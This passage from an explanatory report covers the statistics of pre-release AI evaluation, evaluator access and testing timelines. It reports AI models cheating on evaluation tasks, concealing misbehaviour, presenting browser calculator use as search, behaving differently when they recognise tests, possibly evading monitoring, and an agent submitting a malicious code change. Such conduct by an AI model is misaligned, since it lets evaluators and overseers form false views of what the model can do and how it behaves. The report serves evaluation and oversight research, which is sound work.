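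Suppose three scenarios lead to 1.5, 2.5 and 4.6°C of warming. Replacing the highest with one that leads to 3.3°C cuts the variance between them by about two thirds. This reduction came partly from learning how energy use had developed and partly from choices that had changed that development, not from any measurement of the climate. Faber's distinction between buying knowledge about a system and buying physical changes to it applies here, since closing a coal plant changes future emissions much as replacing a pump changes future failures.

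Whether uncertainty about emissions can be reduced depends on who is trying to reduce it, as well as on the deadline. A government can reduce the uncertainty about its own country's emissions by adopting a policy and keeping to it. A town planning its flood defences has almost no influence on global emissions and cannot discover choices that other people have yet to make. It can study energy markets and climate policy, which may make some futures look less likely, or choose defences that it can raise later if emissions turn out to be high.

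## What more testing can settle about an AI model before release

The developer of an AI model can often get another test result in minutes, whereas nuclear analysts may wait years for another pump failure and climate scientists must wait for the next decade's observations. The amount of data in a pre-deployment evaluation, which tests an AI model's abilities and behaviour before release, therefore depends largely on how much someone will pay for it. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) note in *HiBayES*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, that a single task can easily cost hundreds of dollars for an AI model to solve.

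What the developer learns for the money depends on the quantity of interest. Suppose an AI model answers chemistry questions, and each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The developer might want to know:

- whether the next answer to one particular question will be right
- how often the AI model gets that question right over many tries
- how often it is right across all questions of that kind.

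An AI model that writes text can answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, because it usually picks each word partly at random. A developer can measure how often the model gets a question right by asking it many times. Once the developer knows that the rate is, say, 70 per cent, more tries will not help predict the next answer, just as more records will not help predict when a pump with a known failure rate will next fail. Even from a thousand tries at one question, the developer would learn little about how well the model answers other chemistry questions.

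### The variance of a mean score

Suppose the developer draws m questions independently from a large population of similar ones and tries each of them k times. The variance of the mean score is:

Var(mean score) = B/m + W/(mk)

B, the between-question variance, measures how much the success rate differs from one question to another. W, the within-question variance, is the average scatter of single answers around their question's success rate. The pump forecast had the same kind of split, between chance and the unknown failure rate.

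If B = 0.15 and W = 0.10, they add up to 0.25, which for right-or-wrong answers means the AI model is right half the time overall. The standard error, which is the square root of the measured score's variance, shows roughly how far that score is likely to be from the true average over all such questions.

| Questions (m) | Tries each (k) | Total answers | B/m | W/(mk) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
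| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.0015 | 0.0010 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.0015 | 0.0001 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.00015 | 0.0001 | 0.016 |

Repeating the same questions reduces only W/(mk). Even unlimited tries at the first 100 questions would leave a standard error of 0.039. New questions reduce both terms, so 900 extra answers lower the standard error far more when they go to new questions.

If the questions already exist and only the answers cost money, trying as many questions as possible once each always gives the best estimate of the average. If someone has to write the questions, trying each one more than once can give a better estimate. The best number of tries per question is roughly √(cW/B), where c is the cost of writing a question divided by the cost of one answer, W is the average variance between tries at the same question, and B is the variance in success rates between questions.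 If a question costs $90 to write, an answer costs $10 and the budget is $10,000, one try each at 100 questions gives a standard error of 0.050, three tries each at 83 questions give 0.047, and ten tries each at 52 questions give 0.055.

Under a feasibility definition of epistemic uncertainty, two developers testing the same AI model could classify their uncertainty differently. A developer who has 100 questions and cannot get more can remove at most 40 per cent of the variance, so the other 60 per cent would count as chance. A developer who can pay for 900 new questions can remove 90 per cent, so only 10 per cent would. Neither developer knows how the model would do on questions it has not been asked.

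### From error bars to statistical models

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out this split for AI tests when developers seldom published error bars with their scores. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Asking each question twice instead of once removes a third of the variance, and asking it four times removes half, but no number of tries can remove more than two thirds.

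Miller also showed that the standard error can be too small if it ignores dependence between questions. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. An AI model that misreads one passage may get several answers wrong, much as an error in a shared failure rate affects all ten pumps. In one real result, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

Miller advises against removing the randomness from the answers by turning down the "temperature", the setting that controls it. Without that randomness, the AI model would always be right on a true-or-false question it used to get right 60 per cent of the time, and always wrong on one it used to get right 40 per cent of the time. With evenly spread success rates, W falls from 1/6 to zero but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance of a single-try score stays the same, and repeated tries can no longer reduce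 any of it. In Faber's terms, a developer who turns down the temperature has changed the system instead of learning about it.

More recently, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) at the US standards agency NIST recommended in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* that evaluators state their statistical assumptions. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, evaluators often confuse benchmark accuracy, which is how well an AI model does on one fixed set of questions, with generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

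For benchmark accuracy, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty, so only W/(mk) counts. In the example with 100 questions, the standard error is 0.032 with one try per question and 0.010 with ten. For generalized accuracy, the same answers give standard errors of 0.050 and 0.040. One AI model can therefore be clearly better than another on a benchmark while it remains uncertain which is better at questions of that kind.

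Keller and colleagues tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks and fitted a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. This gives narrower error bars than simple averages do, but it requires more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data. It also separately estimates the variance between repeated tries at the same question and the variance between questions. The AI models averaged about 83 per cent on two sets of reasoning tasks, one about reading simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. Their answers to any one question were more consistent in the table set, while the fallacy set had less variation between questions. Repeated tries are therefore more useful for the fallacy set, and new questions are more useful for the table set.

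Luettgau and colleagues use a hierarchical Bayesian method for tests with very few results, sometimes fewer than 20. It treats the success rates in related subjects as similar but not identical, so results in one subject inform the estimate for another. Suppose an AI model solves two of five tasks in one subject and about 70 per cent in the others. If the method gives the other subjects the weight of ten extra tasks, the estimate for the first subject is (2 + 7)/(5 + 10), or 60 per cent, instead of 40. The industry-wide failure curve helps the owner of one pump in the same way. Both estimates are misleading if the subject or pump really is an exception.

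They also criticise safety rules that take effect at an exact score. Under a threshold of 25 per cent, a score of 24.9 per cent would count as harmless and 25.1 per cent as dangerous. Measuring a score near 25 per cent to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 720,000 independent questions. It makes more sense to estimate the probability that the true success rate is above the threshold. If an AI model gets 24 of 100 questions right and the analyst initially treated every success rate as equally plausible, that probability is about 44 per cent.

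### Right once and right every time

Testing a model on each question several times does little to improve the estimate of its average score, but it is essential for measuring consistency. One AI model might always get the same 97 of 100 questions right and the other three wrong, while another has a 97 per cent chance of getting each question right. Testers cannot tell the two apart by trying each question once. On a randomly chosen question, though, the first has a 97 per cent chance of being right four times in a row and the second only 89 per cent.

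*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in current AI models. The benchmark's 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them, come in groups of four closely related versions. The five best of 18 AI models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions.

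The second figure matters more to someone who wants to leave an AI model to work unsupervised. Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five AI models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so neither figure is a success rate for simple questions in general. They made the test harder on purpose so that it would still find failures.

### Whether the questions resemble real use

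Running more questions or more tries cannot show whether the test questions resemble what people will ask after release. Suppose the AI model is right on 50 per cent of questions like those in the test, but on only 40 per cent of those that users ask. With 100 test questions, the developer's estimate of accuracy in real use is typically off by 11 percentage points. With 1,000, it is still off by 10, although the standard error has fallen by two thirds. Most of the remaining error is what Young calls mechanism-reducible, meaning that only a different source of data would remove it.

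OpenAI has used its own records as such a source. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent conversations between users and an existing AI model, deleted a reply and everything after it from each, and had the new model write a replacement. Another AI model then counted cases of misbehaviour in the new replies. After release, the researchers repeated the count on real conversations to see how accurate the predictions had been.

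*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the simulation's predictions of misbehaviour rates were off by a median factor of 1.5 across several releases. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 84 per cent of the time. OpenAI's tests built from deliberately difficult prompts cover only some of these types, all involving disallowed content. For those types, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed.

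Replaying real conversations also makes the test harder to recognise, which matters because an AI model may behave differently when its instructions look like a test. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. It classed at least 98.9 per cent of traditional tests as tests, but only about 5 per cent of real conversations and about the same share of simulated ones.

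The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which an AI model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation and not from a change in what users asked. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

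This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation, but the evidence covers a few similar releases within one series. Williams and colleagues warn that old conversations may be a poor guide to how people will use an AI model with new abilities or tools. When they replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

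### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures are serious enough to matter even if they almost never happen. If an AI model passes 10,000 representative tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce about 30,000 failures.

To bring the limit down to one expected failure in 100 million uses, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure. The number of tests is always three times the number of uses, so if a test costs as much as a use, testing costs three times as much as the deployment. At one cent per test, 300 million tests would cost $3 million. At $100 per test, which is realistic for some long tasks, they would cost $30 billion.

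Simulated deployments can also miss rare failures. OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by measuring how likely a query is to get a harmful answer from the AI model. A query that gets a safe answer on one try might get a harmful one once in every 10,000 tries. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, p, and use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest values in a large deployment.

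The method works as follows:

1. Draw a set of test queries, for example 1,000, and find p for each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the queries lies above each one.
4. Fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to smaller shares. The score that one query in 100,000 exceeds is a forecast for the worst query in a deployment of 100,000.

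The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many values. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution comes to resemble one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel shape, which gives a straight line.

Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. The table extrapolates from these two points using the straight line and, for comparison, the upper end of a normal (bell-shaped) curve for the scores.

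| Share of queries | Elicitation probability, straight line | Elicitation probability, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 | 1 in 730 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 | 1 in 140 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 | 1 in 45 |

With either curve, a developer who saw nothing worse than 1 in 10,000 should expect to meet much riskier queries after release.

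Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts by having an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking how to make it. Using four AI models from 2024 or earlier, they forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 per cent across their wider set of tests.

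The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores rather than just the highest. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates here, because a developer could wrongly conclude from them that a release is safe.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often AI models would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions, under 100,000 sets of background instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A model's answers to these questions may not reflect what it would do when it can act freely.

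In most of the work on dangerous substances, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it. An AI model can calculate this probability in a single step, but it excludes answers that give the same information in other words. A smaller experiment, which collected repeated answers and counted those with a keyword anywhere in the text, also gave accurate forecasts.

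The method also fits its line to only ten scores, so another sample of queries can give a noticeably different line. The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, but going from 10,000 tests to 100 million uses requires four. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend further, but lacked the resources to check.

They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. That is a strong assumption about people who want harmful answers, since they can reword their queries until one works.

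### More information from each answer

Measuring p by sampling the original AI model takes many answers when p is small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling, which collects answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often and then corrects for the alteration. Suppose one in ten answers from the altered version is harmful, and the altered version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give each of those harmful answers. Each one then counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimated failure rate for the original is 1 in 10,000.

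Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 answers, while brute force needed 10 to 20 times as many. Their results also show that a small test can easily miss such failures. Llama-3.1-8B, a small AI model, gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when each was tried once. After 10,000 tries at each request, 74 per cent of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer.

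Ordinary rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. For that AI model, the probability was about 1 in 7 million for one request and about 1 in 700 for a version with nearly the same meaning. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when the next user words the request differently. Angell and colleagues predicted the worst probability among unseen queries quite well from a sample of reworded ones, but they had split a single collection at random, so the sample and the unseen queries came from the same distribution.

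Other methods also concentrate testing on likely failures. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly shift effort to half-written answers that look likely to end in failure. Their method doesn't need an altered version of the model. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) samples more of the kinds of question where failures cluster, then corrects for the oversampling.

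In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) approach a rare failure in stages. They find the worst tenth of a set of prompts, search among similar prompts for the worst tenth of those, and continue. Four stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. They used as few as 200 tests to estimate how often AI models give extremely long answers. But the prompts came from an artificial distribution that the method constructs, and Eshra and colleagues say the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

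### Does a forecast count as data collection?

Importance sampling, which here draws answers from an altered version of the model, clearly lets testers remove more uncertainty on the same budget. Its estimate of the probability of a harmful answer approaches the true value as the number of answers grows, as long as the altered version can produce every harmful answer that the original can. Under a feasibility definition, a better sampling method can therefore reclassify some uncertainty from chance to ignorance without extra money.

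The 1,000 elicitation probabilities are data, but any extrapolation beyond them depends on the assumed shape of the line. In the table, the straight line and the normal curve agree exactly at both measured points but differ by a factor of three at one query in a million. A larger test could show which is closer, but a developer able to run one would have less need to extrapolate.

The checks by Jones and colleagues give the straight line some support. A developer can get similar support for a new AI model by forecasting from 1,000 queries and checking the forecast on 100,000. Beyond 100,000 queries, the developer is assuming that the pattern continues.

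The pattern could fail to hold without any sign of this in the test. Suppose an AI model always fails when a query contains a certain rare phrase, and one query in a million contains it. A test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1 per cent chance of including the phrase. If the test doesn't include it, the ten highest scores will not reflect the failure. In 100 million uses, the phrase will appear about 100 times. Young's rare observations from region 1 pose the same problem, and no choice of curve solves it.

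Extrapolation to deployment scale is therefore better described as replacing data with a modelling assumption. It could still count as reducing epistemic uncertainty under Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition, which also covers better risk models. It should not count under a definition based on feasible data collection. Otherwise a developer could run 1,000 tests and claim to have reduced the uncertainty about a one-in-100-million failure, when most of the reduction came from choosing a line to extrapolate. The developer can instead publish both the limit from the tests alone and the forecast, along with the assumption behind the forecast.

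*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes changing the AI model so that the forecast works better. During training, the method repeatedly divides a set of tasks into a small part for making a forecast and a large part that stands in for deployment. It then adjusts the model so that results on the small part predict the worst result in the large part. Because this changes the system, it could reduce the uncertainty without any extra tests before release. The developer would still need tests to check whether the predictability carries over to tasks unlike those used in training.

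## Who can collect the data, and when: access and deadlines in AI evaluation

An outside evaluator may learn much less about an AI model than its developer does, even with as much money. The developer holds the model's weights, its training records and the logs of how its staff use it. It also decides which of these an outsider may see, and for how long. Under a feasibility definition, uncertainty about the same fact can be epistemic for the developer but aleatory for the evaluator. It can also be aleatory before release and become epistemic a year later.

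### One question at different levels of access

METR, an independent group that tests AI models, has used two very different levels of access to study how much AI is speeding up research and development at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September 2026, METR (2026) could query the model for ten business days and tested its abilities on five tasks. METR wanted to know whether using the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the company's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling of its pace, and that external testing was consistent with this.

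METR was also carrying out a longer study inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

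These findings do not directly contradict the system card. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one, just short of a doubling. But the longer study changed what METR was willing to conclude. METR drew on the same private data in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

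Some of the useful data already existed inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Adding the scores of recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate and made that argument hard to defend.

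The public has less access than METR did. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and described every removal that mattered to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept private. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could make the uncertainty reducible for Congress without any new measurements.

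Access did not resolve all of METR's uncertainty either. Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to combine it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Wider access might have reduced some of the remaining uncertainty, but Anthropic's own staff already had that access and were still unsure.

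### What each kind of access can reveal

Developers can open an AI model to evaluators in several ways, and each exposes different facts.

| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How often the AI model succeeds, refuses or does harm on the evaluator's prompts | Abilities behind the refusals, and how the model reached an answer |
| Reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers | Whether the model solved a task or found a way round it | Any reasoning that the model does not write down |
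| A version without refusals | What the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards | How well those safeguards work |
| Further training | Whether a little extra training brings out new abilities or strips away safeguards | How people will use the model |
| Internal logs and interviews with staff | What the model does in the developer's own work, and whether monitoring catches misbehaviour | How it will behave with outside users |

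Suppose an evaluator who can only send queries asks 200 questions about a dangerous procedure. The AI model refuses 190 and answers the other ten correctly. The evaluator now knows the refusal rate to within about three percentage points. But ten answers are a poor basis for judging what the model knows, especially if it refused the most dangerous questions. Another 200 questions would probably yield only ten more answers. A version without refusals would answer all 200, so most of the uncertainty about the model's knowledge is what Young calls mechanism-reducible.

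Developers run tests of this sort themselves. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic used a variant with reduced safety training to measure how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. OpenAI gave METR more than ordinary query access for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR received the final version of the model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. The listed access does not include further training of the model.

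When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders no longer need permission to train it further. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 that METR carried out in 2025 without the involvement of DeepSeek, which had published the weights of both. An evaluator with enough computing power could retrain these models after release. For that purpose, it has better access than an evaluator who works closely with a company that keeps its weights private.

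Internal logs are harder for outsiders to replace. OpenAI forecast misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.6 by replaying the company's internal traffic, and an outsider could not do this without OpenAI's records. The logs also matter for interpreting reassuring evidence. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated or concealed misbehaviour. METR was reassured that the company had caught and reported them, because this suggested it would also catch something worse.

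If a later model produced far fewer incidents, METR might become more worried, because the count would fall whether the model had improved or had learned to evade the monitoring. More counts of the same kind could not show which had happened. METR calls this question "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because answering it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

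Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that AI models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so more of the same testing may not help.

### A result that more attempts would not settle

METR's main measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating.

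| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

Running the same tasks again might narrow the interval in the first row, but it would not show which row to use. Leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. This is partly why the upper end of the second interval is almost 900 times the lower end.

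METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had chosen to share. With more time, METR could perhaps have closed the loopholes or written new tasks that were harder to cheat on. The uncertainty about the model's real ability looks epistemic under any definition based on the source of uncertainty, but much of it may not have been reducible before the release.

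### How many days evaluators get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack author miclchen, collects the access periods that developers and evaluators have made public. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. The table gives some of these periods, together with METR's own figure for Opus 5.5. AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation.

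| AI model | Release | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

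Many companies do not disclose how long outside tests last, so these cases may not be typical. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. In the passage miclchen quotes, the appropriate period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods is at least 20 business days. METR had half of that for Opus 5.5, and AISI had less than a sixth for Opus 4.6.

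Halving an evaluation period can cut the testing time by more than half, because evaluators have to do some work before they can get any useful results. An AI model can fail a task because a tool is broken or an instruction is unclear, and the evaluator has to find and fix such faults before attributing a failure to the model. If this takes five working days, a three-day period produces nothing reliable, a ten-day period leaves five days for testing, and a 20-day period leaves 15, three times as many as the ten-day period.

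Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had access to early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 from 24 January 2026, less than two weeks before its release on 5 February. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken significant time. A larger query budget would not have solved that problem.

Access can also end without warning. On 28 July 2026, AISI discovered during a test that an AI agent had submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project. It stopped all related evaluations, ended the runs within an hour of the alert and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. AISI says the combination of conditions in the test does not reflect how developers offer such models to the public. The incident is therefore evidence of what an agent can do, but weak evidence of how often this would happen after release.

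### What evaluators may publish

Even when an evaluator has the data, other people may not be able to use it. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review was about confidentiality, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

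For Opus 5.5, METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment or to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policies. METR accepts no payment for these evaluations, but companies have given it access and let it use their models for free, and it depends on their goodwill for both.

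A feasibility definition has to name the party whose access counts, and the publishing terms show why this is difficult. If the party is METR, its contract determines which uncertainty is reducible. If it is a regulator that has only METR's published report, the developer's redactions matter as well. A government could expand its access by passing a law that let it place its own evaluators inside a company. Uncertainty about the company's internal incidents would then become epistemic for the government once its staff could read the logs, although the company would have known about the incidents for months.

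### Trials that take longer than a release schedule

One of the most important unknowns about a new AI model is how much it would help an untrained person do something dangerous. The model's scores on written questions are only indirect evidence, since a person has to understand its advice and carry it out. A controlled trial measures the help directly. Researchers randomly assign novices to two groups, one with the AI model and one with only ordinary internet access, and compare how many people in each group complete the same harmless laboratory task. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group does better because its members were already more skilled.

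Such trials need many people when few of them succeed. Suppose 10 per cent of novices would complete the task with the internet alone and 20 per cent with the AI model. If each group has n people, the standard error of the measured difference is:

√[(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8)/n] = √(0.25/n)

With 20 people in each group, the uncertainty in the estimated difference is 11 percentage points, which is more than the difference itself. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the researchers need about 200 people in each group. If recruitment takes two months, the laboratory work two months and the analysis one, the researchers will have an answer after five months.

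By then, the developer may have replaced the AI model. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and released Mythos 5.2 in November. A five-month trial of Mythos 5.1 that started in September would still have been running when Mythos 5.2 came out. Its result would still be useful, but only as indirect evidence about the newer model.

Developers can get evidence faster from shorter exercises. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 on an exercise with two scientific tasks, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare-earth elements. Each task had 16 participants and a 16-hour limit. Thirteen participants in the bacteriophage task and 14 in the rare-earth task said they could not have finished in time without the AI model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model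 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the same kind of exercise with Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

This suggests that the newer model saves more time on research and analysis, but does not measure how much it would help a novice. The highest-rated report came from a team of bacteriophage experts. The time savings are also judgements by participants and graders, who did not observe a similar group attempt the task without the model. Repeating the exercise with 160 participants would give a more precise average of the same kind of judgement.

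### Incidents as evidence

Other facts emerge only when people use an AI model, because no tester thinks of every request, tool and mistake. According to the UK government, AISI therefore tests leading AI systems after deployment as well as before. Incidents provide further evidence, which does not always make a developer more confident.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to increased uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. A single pump failure can similarly increase the uncertainty of an analyst who had expected a low failure rate.

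Incident counts are hard to turn into rates because nobody sees every incident. Suppose a developer finds ten harmful acts in a million conversations. The true number is about 20 if its monitoring catches half of all such acts, and about 100 if it catches one in ten. Monitoring another ten million conversations would give a better estimate of how many acts the monitoring catches per million, but would not narrow this fivefold range.

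The developer could resolve this uncertainty by planting known harmful acts in the logs and checking how many the monitoring finds. If it planted 100 and the monitoring found 50, the detection rate would be roughly 40 to 60 per cent, provided the planted acts were as easy to find as the real ones. An outsider who receives only the published count could not run this test. METR's proposals to developers include a method for analysing internal incidents that also examines whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour.

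### Three weeks before release

Suppose a developer will decide in three weeks whether to release an AI model. An outside evaluator can only query the model, and has ten working days to do so. A regulator has a year to decide whether the model may stay on the market, and can require the developer to hand over records of how the model is used. As in the pump example, an uncertainty counts as epistemic for a party if that party can expect to remove at least 10 per cent of the variance. Each party is interested in four quantities.

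The average score on one kind of question is the easiest to measure. If everyone's initial uncertainty about it has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the evaluator's 100 questions would remove 80 per cent of the variance, while the developer or the regulator, with 1,000 questions, would remove 98 per cent.

Suppose the developer, the evaluator and the regulator all expect a harmful act in one of every 100,000 conversations, and give its rate a gamma prior with α = 1 and β = 100,000. Observing n representative conversations removes, on average, n/(β + n) of the prior variance. The developer can replay 200,000 recent conversations and remove 67 per cent. The evaluator has no access to users' conversations and can run 5,000 prompts, which would remove less than 5 per cent even if they perfectly resembled real use. The regulator can examine ten million real conversations and remove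 99 per cent.

The help given to novices is the difference in success rates between the two groups in the trial. If everyone starts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for that difference, a trial with 200 people in each group removes 89 per cent of the variance. Only the regulator has time to run one, so the others have to rely on written tests. If the test score and the real effect both follow a normal curve and have a correlation of r, knowing the score removes r² of the variance. For them, the uncertainty is therefore epistemic only if the correlation is at least 0.32, which removes about 10 per cent of the variance. Nobody can measure that correlation without running trials on several AI models.

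| Quantity | Developer, three weeks | Evaluator, ten working days | Regulator, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on one kind of question | Epistemic | Epistemic | Epistemic |
| Rate of a rare harmful act in use | Epistemic | Aleatory | Epistemic |
| Help given to novices | Depends on how well written tests predict trial results | Depends on the same thing | Epistemic |
| Number of attackers next year | Neither label fits | Neither label fits | Neither label fits |

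Small changes to access or the deadline would alter the table. If the developer let the evaluator replay its 200,000 conversations, uncertainty about the harmful act would become epistemic for both. If the developer postponed the release by six months, it could finish a trial with novices.

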